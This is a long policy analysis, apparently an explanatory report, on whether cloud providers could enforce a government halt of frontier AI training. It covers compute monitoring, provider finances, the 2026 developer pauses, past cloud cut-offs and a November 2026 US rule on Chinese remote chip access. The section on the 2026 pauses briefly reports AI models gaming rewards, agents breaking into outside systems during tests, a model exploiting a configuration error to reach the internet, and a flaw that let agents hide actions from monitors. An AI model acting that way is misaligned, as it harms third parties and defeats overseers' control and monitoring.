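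Bills reveal less about how chips are used at such a site than in an ordinary cloud. Renting chips by the hour leaves a record of use, but the original SpaceX contract set a flat fee of $1.25 billion a month, according to a passage of SpaceX's filing reproduced in Willison (2026). Anthropic owes the same amount whether it uses the chips for training, uses them to serve customers or leaves them idle. SpaceX can still calculate an upper limit on the amount of computation. On the assumptions used earlier for a 90-day run, Colossus 1 could perform about 9 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4. SpaceX would have to measure what the machines were doing to find out whether such a run was happening.

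Power readings can help the provider tell pre-training from inference. In a large pre-training run, where a model learns from an enormous body of text, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. Inference load follows customer demand and usually varies with the time of day. Traffic inside the building can also help, because pre-training moves large, regular volumes of data between nearly all the machines, while inference mostly needs fast links within small groups. The provider can measure the volume and pattern of this traffic without decrypting it.

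Heim and colleagues described another check that relies less on interpreting signals. A developer would declare in advance how it would use its machines, for example to train several small models instead of one large one, and the provider would compare the declaration with the measurements. If the two didn't match, the provider could ask for an explanation and refer the case to the regulator.

The provider can cut off a customer's access to both the chips and the storage that holds saved copies of the model. It can withhold these copies even though encryption prevents it from reading them. A developer that has kept no copy elsewhere could not resume the training run at another provider.

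A sudden power cut destroys any training progress made since the last save, so a sensible order would probably give the developer a few hours to end the run cleanly. The provider would be ready to cut off access if the developer refused.

### Telling training from inference

The measurements are weakest for reinforcement learning, now a very important stage of training. The model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so a large part of a reinforcement learning run can look like a model answering customers, while a smaller group of chips updates the weights. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably recognise large pre-training and inference workloads, but that doesn't show whether providers could recognise a run that mixes the two.

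Internet traffic may help here, since a cluster that produces attempts for a grader doesn't need the constant outside connection that serving customers requires. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its higher-risk research work after a security incident in July 2026, described below. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, as part of a wider security effort begun in April. These changes probably make such clusters easier for a provider to recognise. But the provider could mistake other work for training, because developers also run inference for their own use, for instance to write code.

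To halt Anthropic's training without cutting off its customers, a cloud provider would have to separate the computing used for each. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, at least 66% of it on training, research and internal use. It manages its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides them. Switching off a site like Project Rainier would stop research, but it would also stop Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from answering some customers.

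A provider could try to avoid having to tell training from inference by rationing chips, for example by removing two-thirds of Anthropic's and leaving the rest for inference, but Anthropic could then turn some customers away and use the freed chips for training. Anthropic used 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A third of that is about 400,000, which is two and a half times what a run the size of Grok 4's would need.

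Limiting the connections between chips looks more promising. The provider could divide a site into groups of 1,000 H100-equivalents and block the fast links between them. Each group could still run a large model, but in 90 days it could perform only about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU AI Act's threshold. However, groups could still exchange updates over slower links, and reinforcement learning suits this fairly well because the chips that generate attempts need little contact with one another. The provider would have to limit those links too, without degrading service to customers.

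Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, on machines that the developers don't operate. Epoch AI estimates that counting this compute would raise each developer's total by about 25%. Amazon could suspend Anthropic's account and still let its own customers use existing Claude models. These services account for about a fifth of the enlarged total, so keeping them running would preserve some inference but far from all of it.

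### The providers' financial interest

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion, according to Mint. Its stake is capped at 12% and carries no votes or board seat. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025) reported that Google had invested about $3 billion by October 2025, when it agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs. Google's parent company also has an option to buy up to $10 billion of stock alongside the listing.

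Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and its largest compute supplier. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held roughly 27% of the company, a share that later funding has probably diluted. Microsoft also received close to half of the $34 billion in OpenAI costs examined in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In November 2025, it promised Anthropic up to $5 billion as part of a deal in which Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud.

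Spread evenly over each contract, Anthropic's minimum payments come to about $1.3 billion a month for Google and $0.9 billion for Amazon. SpaceX expects about $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic once it has delivered all the contracted computing capacity. Amazon's Anthropic shares may matter more to it than the payments. Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mostly from those shares, which is more than four times Anthropic's average minimum payment for a quarter. The gain is an accounting entry and could reverse, but it shows how much Amazon could lose if a halt lowered Anthropic's value.

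Oracle is exposed in another way, because all of its roughly $300 billion in the AIStockWire tally comes from OpenAI and it had to raise money to build the capacity. In November 2026, Oracle said the contract was fully funded after a $20 billion raise (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). If OpenAI stopped expanding, Oracle would have few other customers able to take over that much capacity.

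These interests give the providers good reason to lobby against a law allowing a halt, and to fight a halt order in court. Amazon, for example, has tied financing for Anthropic to growth in computing capacity. It has agreed to lend or provide up to $15 billion, and each $5 billion becomes available when Anthropic reaches a set amount of capacity. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors, with incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

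Competition could also make a provider more willing to enforce an order. Google sells its own Gemini models, so an order that stopped only Anthropic would weaken a rival. A general halt would stop Google's training too and remove that advantage. The providers would probably care a great deal about whether the order bound all of them on the same day, since none would want to stop its customers' training while another provider's customers continued.

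A halt that spared inference might cost the providers less than the contract values suggest, at least at first. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the machines. It has also told investors that customers want more compute than it can offer, so it could move chips from training to serving paying customers. But a halt of several years would put in doubt the revenue growth Anthropic needs to keep paying the providers. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year once delivered, against revenue running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter.

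Whom the order names also matters. If a government forbade Anthropic to train, Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments. But an order telling Amazon to withhold machines would make Amazon fail to deliver, and Anthropic might claim a material breach, which is one of its few ways out of the contract. Amazon might well defeat that claim, because commercial contracts often excuse a failure caused by a government order. A provider would still prefer an order addressed to its tenant, or a law that protected it from claims when it complied.

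A legal order would probably leave a provider no choice about cutting off a tenant completely. Amazon would face penalties for refusing, and a regulator could easily check whether a large campus had stopped drawing power. An order would be less effective for a halt that spares inference, because the regulator would rely on the provider to decide which work counted as training. A provider with billions at stake could comply with the order and still interpret every doubtful case in its tenant's favour. The regulator would need its own access to the measurements, and staff who could understand them.

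### The pauses of 2026

Both developers stopped some of their own training during 2026, mostly for security reasons. The details in this table come mainly from four company posts: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The information on the September pause comes from press reports of a later OpenAI statement.

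| Developer | Date | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February | The reinforcement learning run for Mythos Preview, after the model learned to game its rewards | Discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy |
| Anthropic | April | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | Lifted the freeze after about a month |
| OpenAI | By 20 July | Internal access to a model built for long tasks | Built new tests from the failures it had seen |
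| OpenAI | July and August | Research inference that could run code or reach the internet; then, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Resumed work in stages |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted it, but still held back some smaller experiments |
| Anthropic | August | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks | Had resumed most of the training by 31 August |
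| OpenAI | About 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal inference on its frontier models | Resumed on 1 October |

The summer pauses at OpenAI followed an incident in July, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Anthropic acted after finding that its models had entered real computer systems during tests. OpenAI paused training again after one of its research models used a configuration error in September to get limited access to the internet. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

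OpenAI and Anthropic made these decisions themselves. Neither company mentions a cloud provider in its accounts of the summer pauses, and a tenant can take every step they describe with its own software. A provider may have helped without being mentioned, but there is no sign that one ordered or enforced a pause. The decision didn't come from the US government either, at least for the delay to Astra. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

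The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop a run without ruining it. Anthropic went back three days and continued, and OpenAI restarted its largest run after holding it for weeks. Developers can also act fast. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work.

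The pauses were also much narrower than a halt. OpenAI kept training on a smaller scale in August, and Anthropic stopped only the tasks it considered risky. Identifying those tasks requires knowing what the model is being trained to do, which a cloud provider can't learn from power use and network traffic. A provider ordered to reproduce Anthropic's August pause would have had to stop all reinforcement learning or ask Anthropic which parts to stop.

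Outsiders had little way to check the pauses. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems for safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards earlier in the year and found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but as of October they had not verified the fixes. A cloud provider's records could have given some independent evidence about the September pause, such as a fall in activity on the machines OpenAI used for research, but the records would be ambiguous if OpenAI had moved the idle chips to serving customers.

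## Times when a cloud provider cut off a major customer

No government is publicly known to have ordered a cloud provider to stop a frontier training run. The nearest evidence comes from providers that cut off large customers for other reasons. Amazon cut off the social network Parler in 2021. In 2025, Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy and, separately, Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit.

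| | Parler | Nayara Energy | Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Amazon | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Ground | Posts that broke Amazon's acceptable use policy | EU sanctions on Nayara | Terms of service that forbid mass surveillance |
| How long it took | Less than two days from notice | About four days from the sanctions | 50 days from the first press report |
| What stayed on | Nothing | The refinery, but not email or cloud data | Cybersecurity services, Office and Windows |
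| Where the customer went | A minimal website through a Russian-owned service | Back to Microsoft after about eight days | Reportedly to Amazon and Google |

### Parler and the right to suspend at once

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had hosted the social network Parler since 2018. By January 2021, Parler claimed 15 million accounts. AWS says it had complained for weeks about posts that encouraged violence. On 9 January, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. the next day. Parler went offline on the night of 10 January. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021).

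Parler sued the next morning and asked a judge to make AWS restore the service. It relied on a clause that gave either party 30 days to correct a material breach. But the next clause let AWS terminate "immediately upon notice" if it had the right to suspend a customer, which it did if it found the customer in breach. Parler didn't deny that some posts broke the rules. The judge refused the request on 21 January, without making a final ruling on the case.

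The court held a hearing only three days after Parler sued, but Parler would have lost ten days of service even if it had won. A developer that sued after a cut-off would also have its training run stopped while the judge considered its request. It might do better to sue as soon as it heard that an order was coming.

AWS suspended Parler for breaching their agreement, but that ground would be of little help in a halt. Amazon built its Indiana campus for training and running Anthropic's models, for example, so Anthropic doesn't break the rules by training there. The agreement also let AWS suspend a customer for other reasons, but the court order doesn't list them. The judge noted that the First Amendment protects speech from governments, not private companies. A developer stopped by a government order could therefore try constitutional arguments that were no use to Parler.

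Parler couldn't quickly replace its hosting, even though hosting a social network is a fairly ordinary service. On the day of the ruling, it had only a bare-bones web presence, according to *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021). The technical work of moving probably wasn't the only cause of the delay, since other hosts may not have wanted Parler as a customer.

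### Nayara and a dispute over whose law applied

On 18 July 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49.13% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's Outlook, Teams and other cloud services. *Microsoft Restores Services to Nayara Energy Ahead of Delhi High Court Hearing*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, dates the suspension to around 22 July. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global.

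The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported that Nayara said it had lost access to its own data and to software it had fully paid for. Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to intervene, arguing that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension and that Microsoft was acting on its own interpretation of the EU sanctions. According to WorldECR (2025), the court issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing.

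Reports differ on how the case ended. Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site, reported that Nayara withdrew its petition, while Nayara said the court had disposed of it in the company's favour. Either way, Microsoft restored the services before any judge had ordered it to. It was still talking to the EU about "service continuity" at the time, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025).

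Microsoft, an American provider, cut off Nayara, an Indian customer, because of European sanctions, and the dispute went to an Indian court. A US halt order could cause a similar conflict if it covered an American provider's data centres abroad. The provider might comply within days and then face a local court within a week. Microsoft also had to interpret the sanctions itself, and Nayara could dispute that interpretation. An order that named the customer and the service would leave less room for dispute.

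It is unclear how much the suspension hurt Nayara. The company cut back refining, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributed this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Nayara told the court that the suspension had caused serious operational hardship. Once its services were back, however, it said there had been "no disruption to business continuity", according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). Cutting off an AI developer's chips would stop a training run immediately, whereas a refinery can run for a while without its usual email.

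### Unit 8200 and a partial cut-off

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August and disabled some of the unit's services on 25 September. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report.

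Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It kept supplying cybersecurity services to Israel, and the defence ministry kept its Office and Windows licences. Microsoft based the decision on its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, without opening the customer's files. These records contained information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. This supports Heim and colleagues' view that a provider can learn a good deal from its business records.

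But those records had not been enough to reveal the problem. An earlier review had found no breach of the terms of service, according to Microsoft (2025). The Guardian's reporting drew on sources with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Microsoft had also investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The country manager left after that investigation.

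A regulator enforcing a halt would need to know how much computing a customer was doing, which is easier to determine than what is in a recording. It could still face the same difficulty if a provider's local staff knew more about a customer than its headquarters did.

*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials told local media the unit had expected the cut-off, backed up its data and suffered no damage to its operations. The military had reason to play down the loss, but the Guardian also reported that the data appeared to have left the country where Microsoft stored it soon after the first article. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the data to AWS, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). By May 2026,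 Globes was citing estimates that Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google.

The warning left enough time to copy a large amount of data. The Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's Dutch servers in July 2025, though not all of it necessarily belonged to Unit 8200. Copying that much in 50 days takes a steady connection of about 21 gigabits per second, which a large organisation can easily arrange. At the same speed, a developer could copy a saved training run of roughly ten terabytes in a little over an hour.

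Even the short notice Parler got would be far too long if the aim were to stop a customer from moving a half-trained model elsewhere. The provider would have to lock the stored copies of the model before telling the customer.

### Contracts that limit a provider's freedom to suspend

AWS could drop Parler quickly because Parler had accepted terms that favoured AWS. A customer with more bargaining power may get better ones. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a joint contract worth $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military. Internal Google documents described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) set out several limits on what Google could do:

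- Google would have "very limited visibility" into how the government used its services, and could not restrict which information the government moved to the cloud.
- Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away."
- If Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the interpretation that most favoured the customer would apply.
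- Google had to resist foreign governments' requests for access to the data.

Soon after the award, reporters asked a lawyer at the Israeli finance ministry whether the companies could ever end the service. He replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no."

In October 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets, citing leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, reported that Google and Amazon could not withhold service even if Israel broke their terms, and that a company that pulled out would face financial and legal penalties. They also described a coded signal for telling Israel that a foreign authority had obtained its data. The company would pay Israel a sum based on the dialing code of the authority's country, for example 1,000 shekels for the United States.

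Both companies denied wrongdoing in statements to Android Authority (*Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'*, 2025). Google called the accusations false and said a request for proposals "does not reflect a final contract." It said its terms of service and acceptable use policy governed Nimbus. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations, but didn't say whether it could suspend service. The Intercept (2024) had reported that Nimbus ran under "adjusted" terms, and the finance ministry confirmed that the amended terms were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Google could suspend Israel as easily as AWS suspended Parler.

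Terms like these mainly restrict what a provider may do voluntarily. They would not normally excuse an American company from obeying American law, and Google said the idea that it would evade its obligations to the US government was "categorically wrong." But according to the internal documents, Israel has exclusive legal jurisdiction over Nimbus. If a US order covered machines in Israel, Google might have to choose between breaking US law and paying penalties under the contract. A US statute could protect Google from claims in American courts, but an Israeli court would not have to follow it.

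OpenAI and Anthropic also have a lot of bargaining power as customers. Public information about Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon mostly concerns when Anthropic may leave, so it is unclear how easily either provider could suspend it. A government planning a halt would want to read the suspension terms beforehand, or pass a law that overrides them.

### How a frontier developer's position differs

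Many companies sell email, web hosting and storage for recordings, and a customer can usually switch providers in days or weeks. Chips are much harder to replace. If Anthropic lost Colossus 1, the site it rents from SpaceX, it probably could not find a vacant site of that size at any price.

Unlike Parler, Anthropic already rents from several other providers, so it would not need to find a new host willing to take it.

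The provider would also lose much more revenue. SpaceX expects about $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic once it has delivered all the contracted capacity, more than twice the published value of the whole Nimbus deal. None of the three cut-offs cost Amazon or Microsoft nearly that much. Microsoft may yet lose some business from the Israeli defence ministry, whose contract is up for renewal at the end of 2026, but Globes reported that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. The three cases are therefore good evidence that a provider can cut off a large customer quickly, but weak evidence that it would willingly cut off one that brings in billions of dollars a month.

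Amazon and Google could take the Israeli military's business because Microsoft's decision didn't bind them. In 2026, the digital-rights group EFF was still urging both companies to publish an independent assessment of Nimbus, their cloud contract with the Israeli government. A halt order addressed to every large American provider would prevent a customer from switching to another large provider within the United States.

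Customers may respond to cut-offs by relying less on cloud companies. Berger expects security agencies to do this if providers cut them off more often, particularly when the provider is foreign. AI developers have similar reasons to want their own machines. Anthropic has already begun leasing equipment directly, though it gave a different reason for doing so. If a government used cloud providers to stop a training run, developers would have a stronger reason to move future runs to hardware that no provider could switch off.

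## Chinese developers renting abroad and the US rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to limit how much computing power data centres in other countries may rent to Chinese companies. The rule applies to machines that are already running and makes their owners responsible for who uses them. It is probably the closest thing so far to a real-world test of a halt, although it leaves other developers free to train.

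### How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In October 2023 it extended the restriction to chips going to any other country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. But as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the 2023 wording left open whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it.

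A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia servers, keep them in Malaysia and sell computing time to a developer in Beijing. In its earlier guidance on cloud computing, the bureau reasoned that export controls didn't cover this service because a provider of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

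In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, though each customer could receive about 1,700 chips a year without a licence. It would also have put export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models, including some trained abroad with American technology. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement came 18 months later. In the meantime, Chinese companies could not freely buy the best chips, but it appeared that they could rent them.

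Two changes in 2026 left open whether Chinese developers could rent advanced chips abroad. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Buying was still expensive because the US government takes a 25% fee on each chip, according to Tom's Hardware. In June the bureau confirmed that companies with a Chinese parent need a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). The same guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026).

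Most of the renting took place in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, a four- to six-hour flight from China's main technology cities. Chinese AI laboratories still depend heavily on Nvidia's processors, especially for the early stages of training, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a republished Financial Times report. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72% from a year earlier, though this includes some sales to Taiwan and China. Banks and funds paid for much of the data-centre construction. Loans to data-centre companies in Asia-Pacific have grown from almost nothing to more than $49 billion since 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*, a Bloomberg story.

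### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 15 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect four days later, before the public had commented on it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

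The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the press release's wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

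The main provision requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese and certain other companies access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip speed in US export rules. It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 15,832 TPP, so 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s exceed the threshold.

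A company is a covered customer if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, therefore counts as Chinese. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also applies when a customer from elsewhere uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one.

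The bureau also reads the 2023 wording to mean that a chip has always been "for" a Chinese company if that company is the main remote user of the data centre, with more than half of its computing power. This older test and the new threshold cover different cases. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 700 to a Chinese developer, the rental is below the new threshold of 12 million TPP, but the older test covers it. If a data centre with 20,000 H100s rents 1,000 to the same developer, the rental is above the new threshold but too small a share for the older test to apply.

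The rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", so a provider can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among its buildings. These are data centers that share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one, even if their only link is digital. Law firms' summaries differ on whether the threshold applies to each covered customer separately or to all of them together.

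The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. If chips were bought for local customers and the data centre later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, the rule treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the duty to get the licence can fall on the data centre's owner or operator, even if that owner or operator took no part in the original purchase.

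To show that it didn't know of a forbidden use, an exporter has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre that withholds this information to protect its tenants' privacy may therefore be unable to buy chips.

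Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't define "significant" here, though the bureau seems to mean the 12 million TPP threshold. The rule also doesn't identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift.

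The rule exempts one use of the computers. An exporter doesn't need a licence if the covered company uses them only for a commercial recommender system (software that chooses which products or videos to show a user) and the exporter reports the arrangement. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. But according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the introduction to the rule suggests that existing recommender services may continue for only 90 days before they too need a licence.

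Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because the US government sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates that the rule's summary doesn't mention. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

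### Data centres inside the United States

The new control doesn't cover data centres in the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and none of these happens to a chip that stays in Texas. National Law Review notes that the rule's introduction also refers to data centres outside the United States. So this rule would not stop a Chinese company from renting 10,000 chips in Texas, though other laws might.

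The new control covers data centres that American companies operate abroad, and WilmerHale found no exception for them. Microsoft, for example, can bring chips into Malaysia without one of the new country licences, but it would need a licence to rent more than the threshold amount to ByteDance there.

The rule does not cover most of the world's AI chips, because they are in the United States. These include nearly all the chips that American developers are known to train on.

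### What 12 million TPP can train

If each H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, 758 of them do about 3 × 10^17 a second and could perform almost 10^25 in a year. The table shows how long larger computations would take on the same chips.

| Computation | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 10^25 | Just over a year |
| Former US reporting threshold | 10^26 | About 10 years |
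| A run the size of Grok 4's | 5 × 10^26 | About 52 years |
| The same capability after a year of slow algorithmic progress (3×) | 1.7 × 10^26 | About 17 years |
| The same capability after a year of fast algorithmic progress (60×) | 8.3 × 10^24 | About 10 months |

At Heim and colleagues' lower speed, each of these would take nearly twice as long. A run of Grok 4's size would need more than 200 times the threshold to finish in 90 days, so the threshold is very low for a rule against frontier training. This leaves a margin for algorithmic progress that reduces the computing power training needs, though at the fast end of Barnett's range the margin lasts about a year. But such a low threshold also covers a good deal of ordinary business. Five of Nvidia's GB200 server racks exceed it, whether they are used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

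The threshold limits capacity, whereas the EU and US thresholds count the operations in a training run. A provider knows how many chips it is renting out as soon as it signs a contract, and doesn't have to measure what they do. But a small cluster can perform a lot of computation over time. A Chinese developer that rented 750 H100s for three years would never exceed the limit but could perform nearly 3 × 10^25 operations.

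A developer might also rent a little from each of many unrelated providers. To assemble the 160,000 chips in the earlier example, it would need more than 210 data centres, each just below the threshold. Using them all for one training run would arguably link them and bring them under the rule, but each operator would have to find out about the others. Five providers would be enough for a 90-day run of 10^25 operations, which would be much harder to notice.

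### The first effects

Nvidia began to limit renting by Chinese companies before the rule came out. Early in November it told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. This limit was close to the bureau's test of main use but much looser than the new threshold. Under it, a site with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 to Chinese customers, more than six times what the rule now allows without a licence.

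Shortly before the rule's release, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

On 25 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a cloud company that had leased Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, on its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send the company any goods that US export rules cover. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* adds that the Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed broke those rules.

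On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped server shipments to Southeast Asia. Its sources, three people with knowledge of the matter, could not say whether the stop was temporary. Nvidia declined to comment, and Dell, Supermicro and ByteDance did not respond.

Lenders became cautious at about the same time. Bloomberg's sources described the following loans.

| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | What lenders did |
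|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, for sites in Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some delayed a decision to make further checks |
| Aolani, a neocloud in Singapore | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks reassessed the loan |
| Digital Halo, for a site in Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank withdrew and others asked questions |
| GMI Cloud, for chips in Thailand | $300 million | Tencent | At least one fund decided not to take part |

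Together these come to almost $7.8 billion. Outside lending, DayOne Data Centers, whose largest customer is ByteDance, also put off a US stock market listing. ByteDance might drop its deal with Aolani, according to the Financial Times. At the cost per chip of Amazon's campus in Indiana, Aolani's loan would pay for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 13 times the threshold, so the rule affects commercial deals of this kind.

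Weaker evidence suggests that some owners are selling chips. *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Southeast Asia Amid US Export Crackdown*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, describes offers of thousands of Nvidia B300 chips originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, but doesn't name the sellers. If the report is right, the rule may move some chips to other users without reducing the number in use.

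Many companies did not know how to comply. "There's this new rule but no guidance on execution," an executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times. The newspaper wrote that providers had to prove that their users didn't include restricted companies. The rule itself requires providers that serve such companies to get a licence if they want to continue, and the bureau will consider each application individually. A provider could therefore apply for the wrong reason, or conclude that it had no chance of getting a licence.

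These effects appeared within about two weeks, mainly in new shipments and financing, although some of the data-centre companies involved already serve ByteDance or Alibaba. The reports don't mention any provider cutting off a Chinese tenant. Ben Kostrzewa, an international trade lawyer, told Bloomberg that the rule "won't stop all these data centres being built" but would slow the market down. The rule could also take away machines that Chinese developers already use, depending on how many licences the bureau grants. This will become clearer after the February deadline.

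### Whether the bureau had the power to issue it

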